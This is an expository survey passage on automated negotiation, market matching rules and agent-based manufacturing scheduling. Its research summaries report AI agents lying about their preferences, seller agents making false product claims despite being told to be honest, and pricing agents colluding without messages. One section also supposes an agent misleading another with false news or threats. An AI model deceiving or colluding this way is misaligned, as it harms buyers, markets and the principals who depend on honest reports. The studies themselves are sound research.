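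The study compared five sets of rules. Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply to their first choices, and each institution provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best. Rejected applicants try their next choice, and an institution drops the applicant it has kept if it prefers a new one. The *Boston* rules are similar, but every acceptance is final. Suppose Ann prefers school X to school Y, X prefers Ben to Ann, and Y prefers Ann to Cal. Ann and Ben apply to X, and Cal applies to Y. Under deferred acceptance, Ann loses nothing by trying X first, because Y will drop Cal when she applies. Under the Boston rules, Y has already given its only place to Cal, so Ann would have done better to pretend that Y was her first choice.

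Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants, meaning that they cannot gain by submitting a false ranking. *Random serial dictatorship*, in which applicants choose in a random order, and *top trading cycles*, in which they trade the priority that institutions give them, are also strategy-proof. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* cancels claims that hold up other applicants without helping those who make them. It gives applicants better places overall, but they can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

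Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of rules, setting, model and preferences, using five sets of preferences. The models were GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. For comparison, the agents also negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, either with randomly assigned partners or with partners that the applicants chose.

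Formal rules usually led to better matches than free negotiation. A match is *stable* if no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation with random partners never exceeded 60%. Negotiation with chosen partners made nearly every match stable in a few settings, but it was unreliable.

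The agents were also more honest than people. In the two sets of preferences where false rankings could help an agent under the efficiency-adjusted rules, the agents reported truthfully 95% of the time under deferred acceptance and 87% under the adjusted version. People in an earlier experiment, whose instructions the study reused, did so about 55% and 70% of the time. Unlike the agents, people were less honest under deferred acceptance, even though it guarantees that honesty is best. Under the Boston rules, the agents often lied, and many of those that did got better places.

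This fits the theory well, but the results for top trading cycles do not. Although those rules are strategy-proof, Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rules. GPT showed the opposite pattern. False rankings under the adjusted rules also often left the agent that submitted them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents misunderstood the more complicated procedures or tried to be too clever, though they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

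Changing the wording of the same problem from schools or nurseries to jobs also made GPT's agents less honest, although their incentives stayed the same. Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither, so they may have recalled published advice about well-known rules. Their honesty under those rules is therefore weaker evidence that they would work out the best strategy under new ones.

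Smaller tests show that truthful bidding depends on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gave two of Meta's Llama models the same strategy-proof bidding task 30 times each. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B won with a truthful bid only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The outcome was still efficient in all 60 trials, but the untruthful bids could have made the wrong bidder win if a rival's value had been closer to 90.

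Telling agents to be honest is a poor substitute for good incentives. Yu and Peng (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had agents write product listings in a competitive online market. Even when told to be honest, the agents made false claims in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. Yu and Peng designed reputation penalties that make honesty a seller's most profitable choice, even if the marketplace doesn't know the truth about each product. On all four models, their method produced the highest overall welfare of any policy they tested.

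Rules that make it unprofitable for one agent to lie may still fail if several agents act together. In the telephone auction, the carrier with a cost of 20 could agree with the winner to bid 24. The winner would then receive 23 instead of 20, and the two could share the extra 3 cents. Game theorists have studied rules that resist such agreements, but agents may not need an agreement to collude. Anthropic's sellers matched prices without a private channel. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that pricing agents can learn to collude without exchanging messages, and that the classical definitions of resistance to collusion do not cover such cases.

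## Making offers when the other side's preferences are unknown

An agent can use the bargaining theories of Nash, Rubinstein and Zeuthen to set a price only if it knows a good deal about the other side. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents built to negotiate without this knowledge. The problem comes from British Telecom's procedure for quoting a customer a price for a network. A customer service agent hires an outside firm to check the customer's credit, and bargains with that firm's agent over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. It also negotiates with the design department, which may need a site survey and legal advice. No agent knows the others' preferences or deadlines, or even whether any deal is possible.

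An agent cannot calculate the best joint deal without knowing the other side's utility function. Faratin and colleagues therefore gave their agents *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually produce acceptable results but do not guarantee the best ones.

Each agent still needs a way to compare whole contracts by its own standards. It gives every issue j a weight w_j, with weights that add up to 1, and scores each possible value x_j of that issue between 0 and 1. Its utility for a contract over n issues is the weighted sum

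V(x) = w_1 × V_1(x_1) + … + w_n × V_n(x_n).

If a buyer cares equally about price and delivery, and a contract scores 0.25 on price and 1 on delivery, its utility is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. This *additive* form is easy to compute, but it assumes that the issues don't affect each other's value, so it can't represent a buyer who values fast delivery only if the parts are of high quality.

### Conceding as time runs out

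The simplest heuristics make an agent's offer depend on how much of its time it has used. For a buyer, the offer at time t is

offer(t) = lowest price + a(t) × (highest price − lowest price),

where a(t) rises from its opening level k to 1 at the deadline T:

a(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t / T)^(1/β).

The parameter β determines when the agent concedes. Suppose the buyer's agent opens at 60, so that k is 0, and may go up to 100. Halfway to the deadline, a late conceder with β = 0.2 has a(t) = 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and offers 61.25. An early conceder with β = 5 has a(t) = 0.5^0.2, or about 0.87, and offers about 94.8.

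| Share of time used | Late conceder (β = 0.2) | Steady conceder (β = 1) | Early conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.00 | 70 | 90.30 |
| 50% | 61.25 | 80 | 94.80 |
| 75% | 69.50 | 90 | 97.80 |
| 90% | 83.60 | 96 | 99.20 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers call agents that concede late *Boulware* agents, after a General Electric executive known for making take-it-or-leave-it offers to unions. If a workshop lowers its price steadily from 100 to 60 over the same period, the buyer that concedes late pays about 70, the one that concedes steadily pays 80 and the one that concedes early pays about 90.

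Conceding late is risky when the other side may leave first. Suppose the workshop cannot sell below 80 and has to leave halfway through the buyer's time. A buyer that concedes late is still offering only 61.25 at that point, so the talks fail, even though both firms would have accepted any price from 80 to 100. In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, however, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings proved that two agents with time-based tactics and the same deadline always agree on a single issue if their acceptable ranges overlap, because each has reached its reservation value by the end.

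### Responding to scarcity and to the opponent

An agent can run out of resources other than time. In one version of the formula, a(t) = k + (1 − k) × e^(−r), where r is the amount of some resource that remains. If r is the number of suppliers still negotiating with the buyer and k is 0, the buyer offers about 62 when three suppliers remain and about 74.70 when only one does. In another version, the deadline moves later as more partners join and earlier as the talks get longer.

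An agent under less pressure can imitate its opponent, which protects it from conceding a lot for nothing. Suppose the workshop's agent cuts its price from 100 to 90. An agent that copies the absolute change raises its own offer from 65 to 75. An agent that copies the proportional change multiplies 65 by 100/90 and offers about 72.20, conceding 7.20 in return for 10. Proportional imitation therefore favours the side making the lower offers. In their first experiments, Faratin and colleagues were surprised to find buyers doing better than sellers, and the gap shrank when they removed the imitators. Imitation also depends on the opponent making concessions to copy, and Sierra and colleagues point out that two imitators with no time limit might negotiate forever.

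Agents can also blend tactics. If the time-based rule gives 70 and the imitative rule gives 75, an agent that weights the time-based rule three times as heavily offers 71.25. It can shift more weight to that rule as its deadline approaches.

Faratin and colleagues tested nine groups of unblended tactics against one another in 200 randomly generated settings, with price as the only issue and a deal always possible. When there was plenty of time, steady conceders did best, followed closely by imitators. The researchers had expected late conceders to earn the most, but these agents made significantly fewer deals, although they earned high utility from the ones they made. Late conceders also exchanged the most messages, and they fell behind early conceders when each message carried a charge. With short deadlines, early conceders did better than late ones even without the charge, and steady conceders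 still did best.

These rankings depend on which tactics the opponents use, so they may not hold for another population of agents. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) describes this as a general weakness of heuristic agents. Because their behaviour is so hard to predict, designers have to test them in extensive simulations.

### Trading price against delivery

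When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent can also make its offer better for the other side without making it worse for itself. Suppose the price of the parts can range from 60 to 100 and delivery can take 10 to 30 days. The buyer weights price and delivery at 0.5 each, while the workshop weights price at 0.8 and delivery at 0.2. Scores change evenly across each range, so a price of 80 scores 0.5 for both firms, as does delivery in 20 days.

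| Deal | Buyer's utility | Workshop's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80, in 20 days | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90, in 10 days | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 70, in 30 days | 0.375 | 0.400 |

Paying 10 more for delivery 10 days sooner helps both firms, and the opposite trade hurts both. An agent that doesn't know the workshop's weights cannot tell from its own utilities which trade the workshop would welcome.

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, proposed a way to search for such deals. Among the contracts worth the same to it as its last offer, the agent proposes the one most similar to what the other side last asked for. If the buyer last offered 80 in 20 days, it would be equally happy with 70 in 25 days or 90 in 15 days. If the workshop has just asked for 95 in 18 days, the buyer proposes 90 in 15 days, the closer of the two.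 This raises the workshop's utility from 0.50 to 0.65 and leaves the buyer's unchanged.

Similarity is a better guide if the agent also estimates how much each issue matters to the opponent. A common approach is to assume that an opponent concedes first on the issues it cares about least. Suppose the workshop asks for a price of 100 with delivery in 30 days, then 98 in 24 days, then 96 in 18 days. It has moved through 10% of the price range and 60% of the delivery range. If the buyer's agent sets each issue's weight in inverse proportion to the movement on that issue, it estimates 0.86 for price and 0.14 for delivery, close to the true 0.8 and 0.2.

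The estimate can easily be wrong, because a workshop that cared mostly about delivery could make the same three offers while holding its price firm as a bluff. More elaborate methods start with many candidate utility functions and favour those that make the opponent's offers look like a sensible series of concessions, but they too must assume something about how the opponent concedes.

### The yearly competition and MiCRO

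The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) gives designers a common test for such methods. Its test problems, called domains, each consist of a few issues with fixed lists of values and a private utility function for each agent. Domains vary widely in size; four that *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) took from the 2015 competition had between 18 and 11,250 possible deals. The format has changed from two agents to three, and from additive utilities to more complicated or partly unknown ones.

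Every entrant negotiates with every other under a deadline. The main measure has been the average utility an agent earns for itself. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that evaluations also cover how often an agent reaches a deal, the sum of all parties' utilities, and how far the deals are from the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Most of the successful entrants modelled their opponents. They assumed an opponent would concede as time passed, predicted how far it would go, and refused to settle for less. This works well against time-based agents. But if every agent adapts to its opponent, a stubborn agent can make high demands and wait for the others to adapt.

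In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy*, de Jonge (2022) tested whether modelling the opponent was necessary. His agent, MiCRO, ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and proposes the best one first. Each time the opponent makes an offer it has not made before, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its list. If the opponent repeats an old offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. It ignores how much the opponent concedes and needs only its own ranking of the deals, not numerical values for them.

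Suppose two MiCRO agents negotiate the sale above, with prices of 70, 80 or 90 and delivery in 10, 20 or 30 days. The buyer's agent opens with 70 in 10 days, and the workshop's agent opens with 90 in 30 days. The buyer's agent then offers 80 in 10 days, and the workshop's agent offers 90 in 20 days. The deal of 90 in 10 days ties for third place in both agents' rankings, so they agree on it by the fourth round. It has the highest product of utilities of the nine possible deals, and the agents found it without estimating each other's weights.

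De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top three or four agents from each of four competitions:

| Entrants from | MiCRO's average utility | Best rival's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2013 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 2019 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These averages include games between an agent and a copy of itself, where MiCRO did particularly well. Without those games, it tied for first place with the best agents from 2012 and 2019. The 2018 and 2019 entrants were also at some disadvantage, because their designers had built them for three-way talks or for partly unknown preferences. In the competition itself, MiCRO came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023.

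MiCRO's success has a lot to do with the domains. Two MiCRO agents move down their lists at the same speed, so they meet at a deal that ranks about equally high on both. In most ANAC domains, that deal is close to the Nash solution. De Jonge calculated the lowest utilities to which MiCRO would have to concede against a consistent opponent, and in 29 of the 35 domains from 2012 and 2013 they were within 0.1 of the Nash solution for both sides. A less symmetrical domain would be harder. If the workshop liked its top fifty deals almost equally, while the buyer lost a lot of utility with each step down its own list, the buyer would give up far more than the workshop before they reached a deal.

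A high score in these domains is weak evidence that an agent's opponent model is good, since an agent without one can score just as high. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to negotiation in general, and he offers MiCRO as a benchmark for testing other agents rather than as a tool for real negotiations.

Three-agent domains may have a similar weakness. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues wrote a version of MiCRO that concedes again only when each opponent has made at least as many concessions as it has, and this version outperformed the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018.

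### A freight market with rivals and scarcity

An ANAC agent that reaches a deal keeps it, but in many markets an agent can agree on a price and then lose the customer to a rival. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) tested agents that face this risk in a simulated freight market. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for freight.

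The tournament had nine types of agent, each appearing once as a shipper, which wants a low price, and once as a carrier, which wants a high one. Every shipper negotiated over price with every carrier at the same time, with six turns per side. The deferred acceptance rules then matched each shipper with at most one carrier, based on each side's preferences among the agreed prices. A matched carrier earned the difference between its price and the route's reference price, and an unmatched carrier earned nothing.

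De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran 400 negotiations with all nine types on both sides. They then made either carriers or shippers scarce by removing two types from that side. They rotated through all 36 possible pairs, running 432 negotiations in each condition. The table shows how often each type of carrier found a match and its average margin in dollars, counting unmatched negotiations as zero.

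| Carrier's method | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2: copies OPT2's offers and has learned when to accept | 79%, 99 | 84%, 112 | 62%, 65 |
| RL: reinforcement learning in one-to-one talks | 62%, 90 | 84%, 142 | 16%, 41 |
| OPT2: OPT with a forecast of the opponent's next offer | 80%, 84 | 91%, 114 | 69%, 64 |
| OPT: picks the offer with the highest expected value | 79%, 80 | 87%, 79 | 76%, 75 |
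| IS: tests offers against guesses at the opponent's limit | 69%, 71 | 82%, 115 | 23%, 31 |
| ML: copies OPT2's offers only | 89%, 46 | 94%, 61 | 86%, 60 |
| RL2: reinforcement learning among rivals | 92%, 29 | 93%, 36 | 92%, 36 |
| RV: fixed rules, plus a check on whether to continue | 92%, −22 | 93%, 0 | 89%, −40 |
| R: fixed rules | 93%, −46 | 93%, −19 | 94%, −62 |

In the balanced market, the top four carriers were statistically tied. The reinforcement learner RL, trained by trial and error, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell to 16%, compared with 62% in the balanced market. It had been rewarded for closing a deal at a good price with a single opponent, so in training it had never lost an agreed deal to a cheaper rival. Like a late conceder, it made few but profitable deals, earning about 255 dollars per match (average margin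 divided by match rate) when shippers were scarce, compared with about 146 in the balanced market. Its average margin still fell by more than half, which put it fifth among the nine carriers.

Training among rivals did not solve the problem. As a carrier, RL2 kept its match rate above 90% but earned little. As a shipper, it earned significantly less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced one negotiation in which it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carriers accepted at once. They attribute this to a flaw in its training, in which the input describing an agent's other negotiations never varied, so RL2 never learned to hold out when it had good alternatives.

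Carriers using the simplest rules earned the least, which seems to contradict de Jonge's results. But this tournament did not include MiCRO, and its difficulty came from competition for partners rather than from the utility functions. The advantage of more elaborate methods also depended on the role. Among shippers in the balanced market, the simple agent R had the second-highest average profit, while OPT2 and ML2 came seventh and eighth. When carriers were scarce, none of the 36 comparisons between shippers showed a significant difference.

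De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models in a smaller version of the market, where each competed with R, OPT2 and ML2. The models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2, the two strongest engines in this test, and won none. Against R they lost ten comparisons and won four, but two of the wins went to models that often failed to trade. Those models scored zero on the days they made no deal, while R traded at a loss.

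These results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The models were open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, and none was a frontier system in 2026. Each received a single fixed prompt and ran on one workstation. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found a match in only 2.5% of negotiations because it usually exceeded the 90-second limit for a reply. The strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of all the shippers, but its lead was not statistically significant. A later section covers how frontier models bargain.

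### Arguments that change preferences

The heuristic agents above exchange only offers and treat each side's preferences as fixed. Rahwan and colleagues object that preferences may be incomplete or based on mistakes. For example, a buyer might pay extra for a make of car because it wrongly believes that make is safer. A crash-test report could correct this belief, but exchanging offers would not.

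In *argumentation-based negotiation*, agents can give reasons for their offers. An employee who has been refused a large raise might point to her achievements that year, and her manager might then agree. The manager could also offer shorter working hours, which adds a new issue to the talks. Agents can also apply pressure through promises or threats. A manager who wants a project finished sooner could promise the team a raise or threaten to fire them. Sycara's PERSUADER used arguments of this kind.

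As Jennings and colleagues point out, an argument can also change how the other agent rates the possible deals. Suppose the buyer's agent is about to settle for 80 in 20 days. The workshop's agent tells it that a competitor will soon launch a similar product. The buyer's agent then raises its weight for delivery to 0.7, lowers its weight for price to 0.3, and accepts 98 in 12 days.

The buyer's utility fell from 0.500 to 0.475 by its old weights but rose from 0.500 to 0.645 by its new ones, so it is hard to say whether the buyer has done well. If the news about the competitor is true, the new weights are the better measure and the argument helped the buyer, but if it is false, the workshop has misled the buyer into a worse deal. A contest like ANAC, which scores agents by utility functions fixed in advance, would record a loss in both cases. To judge the argument properly, an evaluator would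 need to know the facts and what the buyer's principal would want after learning them.

Agents that argue also have more parts to test, such as those that judge incoming arguments, generate new ones and choose which to use. When such an agent does well, any of these parts could be responsible. Jennings and colleagues cite a proof that agents reach agreement faster by arguing if they prefer the arguments most likely to lead to agreement. But a false claim or a threat can also speed up agreement, so faster agreement does not mean that both principals are better off.

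## Mediator agents in distributed manufacturing

A factory that makes many products on shared machines needs a schedule of which machine does which operation and when. Manufacturers traditionally compute this schedule centrally and pass it down through layers of software, so a breakdown or a changed order can disrupt the whole schedule. In Eureka's *Intelligent agents take control*, Duncan McFarlane, director of an automation research centre at Cambridge, says that even losing or adding one machine forces changes to the software for planning, scheduling and manufacturing orders.

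The Contract Net has no central schedule to repair, but its bidding can take many messages, and the factory's output can suffer. In a shop with 50 machines, five of which can grind, the agent for a grinding job that has no list of suitable machines must send 50 announcements to get five bids. The award brings the total to 56 messages. Chiu, in *A learning-based methodology for dynamic scheduling in distributed manufacturing systems*, notes that factories in which every machine has full autonomy often have low productivity, and attributes this mostly to poor scheduling.

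A factory mediator, which coordinates agents belonging to one company, is a compromise between central control and full autonomy. It keeps a record of what each machine can do and runs the bidding, but each machine still prepares its own bid. With a mediator, the grinding job takes 13 messages: one request to the mediator, five announcements, five bids, one award and one message reporting the result to the job.

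The saving comes from the mediator's record rather than its role as a go-between, since a job with its own list of grinders would need only 11 messages. But every job would then need its own list, and someone would have to correct every list whenever a machine was added or removed. Shen and Norrie, in *A Hybrid Agent-Oriented Infrastructure for Modeling Manufacturing Enterprises*, argue that a change in the factory should require an update only to the mediators. They give no measurements of how much message traffic this saves.

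### From database mediators to clusters of machines

The term "mediator" comes from database research. In *Mediators in the architecture of future information systems*, Wiederhold (1992) addressed the problem of combining information from several databases that represent and structure data differently. He proposed software modules, called mediators, that would sit between users' programs and the databases and resolve these differences.

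Researchers at the University of Calgary took up the word in the 1990s and used it for two different systems. Gaines, Norrie and Lapsley, in *Mediator*, describe one that stays close to Wiederhold's idea. It links drawings, parts lists and other files from programs that nobody designed to work together, so that an engineer can open them all from one map of the project. The other is Maturana and Norrie's system for assigning work to machines. It has three levels of coordinating agents, which the Knowledge Science Institute describes as follows:

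- The *template mediator* coordinates the whole system. It holds the templates from which it creates the other coordinating agents.
- A *data-agent manager* belongs to each cluster, a temporary group of agents that the system forms for a subtask.
- *Active mediators* work inside the clusters, alongside the agents for whatever machines and tools the subtask needs.

Suppose an order arrives for a metal housing that needs milling and then grinding. The system splits the order into two subtasks and forms a cluster for each. The milling cluster contains agents for the milling machines and cutting tools that could do the work, and they negotiate over which will do it. The coordinating agents also fit the two clusters' plans together, because grinding cannot start until the milling is done. Once a cluster finishes its task, the system dissolves it.

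A milling machine may be a candidate for several jobs at once, so its agent makes a copy of itself, or *clone*, for each negotiation, and the negotiations run in parallel. Shen and Norrie suggest running the clones on the mediator's computer, which would save communication time when the machines are far away. However, two clones may offer the same free hour to different jobs. In the later Calgary system, a machine reserves an hour only when it wins an award, so its offer of that hour to the other job would then be out of date. Bids in that system also list the machine's other free times, which the mediator can use instead.

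*Distributed Agent Systems for Intelligent Manufacturing* (Norrie and Gaines, 1996) describes an early prototype that ran on three networked workstations. Each machine's agent had information on the machine's abilities, tooling and production schedule. Each tool's agent recorded the tool's shape and the precision it could achieve with a particular machine and material. A permanent matchmaker and several temporary mediators brought these agents together.

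### Brokering and recruiting

Maturana and Norrie's system became known as MetaMorph because its structure changes with the tasks it receives. Its mediators connect agents in two ways. In *brokering*, an agent sends a request to the mediator, which works out what the request requires, finds suitable agents and forwards the message to them. The requesting agent need not know that those agents exist. In *recruiting*, the mediator finds suitable agents in the same way but then connects them directly to the requester and takes no further part in the exchange.

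Whether a mediator relays messages between agents or only introduces them affects how much traffic it has to handle. Suppose a job and a machine need to exchange ten messages. If the mediator relays them, each message is sent twice, for a total of 20. If it introduces the agents, they exchange the ten messages directly, and the mediator handles only the request and the introduction, for a total of 12. But a mediator that relays messages can replace a failed machine without the job's agent having to find a new partner, and it has a record of what the agents have agreed. After an introduction, it has such a record only if the agents report back.

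### One job through MetaMorph II

In 1997 the Calgary group began MetaMorph II, a larger version meant to connect scheduling with design, supplies and marketing. Shen and Norrie imagine a customer in a furniture factory's showroom who asks for a set that is not in the catalogue. If the database has no price or delivery date for the set, the system plans its production to work them out.

Say the customer wants a table. A *part agent* represents the table and holds its design data, due date and plan. The first task is to mill the top:

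1. The request goes to the *resource mediator*, which passes it to the *machine mediator*.
2. The machine mediator announces the task to the machines that, according to its records, could do it.
3. Each machine's agent works out its processing time and cost and checks its existing reservations. It then asks a *worker mediator* for an operator and a *tool mediator* for tools, and each of these runs its own round of bidding.
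4. The machine's agent sends a bid with its time and cost, the proposed start and finish, its other free times, and the worker and tools it would use.
5. After a set period, the machine mediator picks a bid, mainly by cost, and sends an award. The winning machine reserves the time and sends awards to its worker and tools, which nobody has booked until then.
6. The machine mediator tells the part agent which resources it has chosen and which others could do the job.

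The inner rounds of bidding matter because the cheapest machine may need an expensive operator. Suppose three machines bid with these costs:

| | Machine | Worker | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 30 | 20 | 5 | 55 |
| Machine B | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| Machine C | 28 | 30 | 10 | 68 |

Machine C is the cheapest to run but the most expensive once its operator and tools are included, so A wins. B and C stay on the part agent's list as reserves. If A breaks down, the part agent can approach B without a new round of announcements, as long as B still has time free. The design included this direct contact, but in the prototype that Shen and Norrie describe, part agents still sent every request through the resource mediator.

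The factory can also ask the workers first and have them look for machines. Shen and Norrie let the choice depend on the factory's circumstances. Asking workers first would make sense where skilled operators are scarcer than machines.

Products with the earliest due dates go first, and each part agent requests its next task only when its current one is scheduled. The machine mediator therefore chooses the best bid for one task at a time, which is also a weakness of the Contract Net. Because the mediator receives all the bids, it could compare combinations of them, but Shen and Norrie left scheduling for groups of parts to future work. Gondowidjaja (2008) provides some evidence that this would be worth doing. In a simulated workshop, coordinated production strategies were significantly more efficient than letting each agent optimise its own behaviour.

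### Breakdowns and urgent orders

When an urgent order arrives, the resource mediator first tries to schedule it in the usual way. If there is no room, it looks for orders scheduled to finish well before their deadlines and releases their reservations, one order at a time, until the urgent order fits. It then reschedules those orders.

Suppose the factory plans to finish a batch of chairs on Tuesday, although the customer doesn't need them until Friday. An urgent table has to be ready by Wednesday, and every suitable machine is busy. The mediator gives the chairs' Tuesday slot to the table and moves the chairs to Thursday. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the chairs will still be ready by Friday. If Thursday and Friday were already full, the table would be on time but the chairs would be late.

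The system handles breakdowns with the same procedure. If the failure destroys the product, the system treats the replacement as a new urgent order and reschedules all its tasks. If the product survives, the system reschedules only the unfinished tasks. It responds similarly when a late task would delay the next one. After a cancellation, it only frees the reserved times, unless so many machines are now idle that it is worth rescheduling every task that has not started. Shen and Norrie add that it may then be cheaper to leave some machines switched off.

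### Forecasts, stored solutions and test results

The most detailed results come from the first MetaMorph. In *Learning in Agent-Based Manufacturing Systems*, Shen, Maturana and Norrie (1998) simulated two shop floors that together had to make 100 each of three metal parts. One floor had three machining centres, three grinders and 43 tools, and the other had three machining centres and 35 tools. A permanent mediator asked both floors for plans and costs, then assigned 190 parts to the first and 110 to the second.

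Eight jobs finished late. Shen and colleagues attribute this to an overloaded factory, which may be right, but they did not run another scheduling method on the same orders. A better schedule might have had fewer late jobs on the same machines, so the number of late jobs is weak evidence of how good the mediator's choices were.

The system also ran simulations of the near future to see whether its schedule was realistic. It scored a schedule by

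H = w1 × (average flow time / average due time) + w2 × (latest completion time / average due time) + w3 × (late jobs / all jobs),

where flow time is how long a job spends in the factory, and the managers choose the weights w1, w2 and w3. A lower H is better. The system then divided the forecast H by the H of the current schedule. If the ratio fell outside set limits, it replaced the current schedule with the forecast one.

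Suppose the weights are all 1/3, the average due time is 1,000 minutes, and the schedule has an average flow time of 400 minutes, a latest completion at 1,200 minutes and 2% of jobs late. Then H is 0.54. If the simulation instead gives 500 minutes, 1,400 minutes and 10%, H rises to about 0.67 and the ratio is 1.23. If the upper limit is 1.1, the system would adopt the forecast schedule.

In the test, the system ran eight such forecasts, and all of them predicted worse results than the schedule did, mainly because the schedule left out traffic among the automatic vehicles that carried parts around the floor. These vehicles had to avoid each other and wait for batches to build up. The forecasts made the schedule's estimates of delays more realistic but did not remove the cause of the delays.

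MetaMorph's mediators could also store solutions. When a request matched a product the factory had made before, the mediator contacted only the machines and tools that had worked last time. When both shop floors reused stored solutions, planning was 100 to 500 times faster than normal, though the parts took as long to make as before. When only one floor reused its solutions, planning was no faster, because the mediator above them had to wait for the other floor's answer before it could compare costs.

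### The mediator's records and workload

That wait is a small example of a more general problem. Shen and Norrie acknowledge that a system organised around mediators may have some of the drawbacks of central control, including bottlenecks. Shen and colleagues also expected the stored-solution method to slow down as the number of products and the size of the factory grew, because each mediator had to search everything it had stored. Using many mediators and clones spreads the load, but any agent whose answer all the others need can still delay them.

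A mediator can also offer a job only to machines whose records show they can do it. If engineers fit a milling machine with a grinding head but nobody updates its record, the machine mediator in MetaMorph II would never announce a grinding job to it, and the factory might turn down an order it could have filled. Under an open Contract Net announcement, the machine's agent would see the job and could bid for it.

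The choice of machine also depends on the costs and times in the bids. One company owns all the agents, so they have little incentive to misreport these figures, but the figures can still be wrong. If worn tools have slowed machine A and its agent still bids using last year's processing time, A will keep winning jobs and finishing them late.

*MetaMorph* (Maturana, Shen and Norrie, 1999) reports results from a simulated factory, and Shen and Norrie (2001) still describe a prototype. The published tests therefore do not show how serious these problems would be in a working factory.

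### Production 2000+, an auction without a mediator

Other designers applied bidding to factories without a mediator. In the 1980s H. Van Dyke Parunak worked on a control system usually called YAMS (Yet Another Manufacturing System). It divided production tasks through a negotiation like Smith's, as Parunak explains in *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net* (1987, reissued in 2012).

The best-documented industrial trial is Production 2000+, a line for machining engine parts that DaimlerChrysler built with several partners. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes a system in which every workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has an agent. When a workpiece enters the line or leaves a machine, its agent invites bids for the remaining operations. A machine that can do the next operation replies with how many workpieces it is responsible for and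 how many of the remaining operations it could do in a row. The workpiece goes to the machine responsible for the fewest workpieces, and the number of operations breaks ties.

The count includes workpieces that the machine has finished but that have not yet found another machine. Suppose machine A has one workpiece waiting and two finished ones with nowhere to go, while machine B has two waiting and none finished. A has the shorter queue, but its count is 3 and B's is 2, so the next workpiece chooses B. Choosing B makes sense because the stuck workpieces are a sign that the machines after A are overloaded.

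Each machine also has a maximum count, at which it normally stops accepting work. If a grinder slows down and reaches its maximum, workpieces pile up at the milling machines before it until those reach theirs. The shortage of capacity spreads back up the line to the loading station, which then feeds in fewer workpieces. This keeps the conveyors from jamming without any agent needing an overview of the line.

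A rule like this could bring the line to a standstill. Suppose two machines are full and each holds finished workpieces that can only go to the other. Neither can accept anything until the other does. To prevent this, a full machine still bids but adds a warning. A workpiece may accept such a bid only if it has no other and no machine further along the line has bid. Its move takes the second machine over its limit but frees a place at the first, so their combined load stays the same. Bussmann and Schild proved that the line cannot lock up. They also proved that the total number of workpieces stays within the machines' combined limit, as long as each loop in the material flow has only one entry point.

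In a typical simulation, with 36 machines and 63 hours of production, the line averaged 70.54 workpieces an hour under the auction, about 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. DaimlerChrysler's lines at the time reached at most 75% of theirs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the agents, because Production 2000+ also had at least two machines for every operation and conveyors that could carry a workpiece past a broken machine. A central program might have done well with the same equipment.

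The simulations used real product types, processing times and breakdown patterns. Bussmann and Schild also tried a harder mix, in which every workpiece could be a different type. They call the performance satisfactory, but the problem was too complex for them to calculate the optimum.

In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed the system at a plant in Stuttgart, as a bypass to an existing line for cylinder heads. Its output was nearly as high as the simulations had predicted. The company later moved it, added two machines, and used it for five years, until that type of cylinder head went out of production. This is much stronger evidence than any of the MetaMorph tests, but it supports bidding without a mediator.

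### PROSA and the advisory scheduler

PROSA, a design from the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, has a central scheduler that can only give advice. *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (Van Brussel, Wyns and colleagues, 1998) describes the agents that make up PROSA. They are called *holons*, a word the writer Arthur Koestler coined for things that are both wholes in themselves and parts of something larger. A *resource holon* controls a machine or other equipment, a *product holon* holds the instructions for making a type of product, and an *order holon* is responsible for getting one order made.

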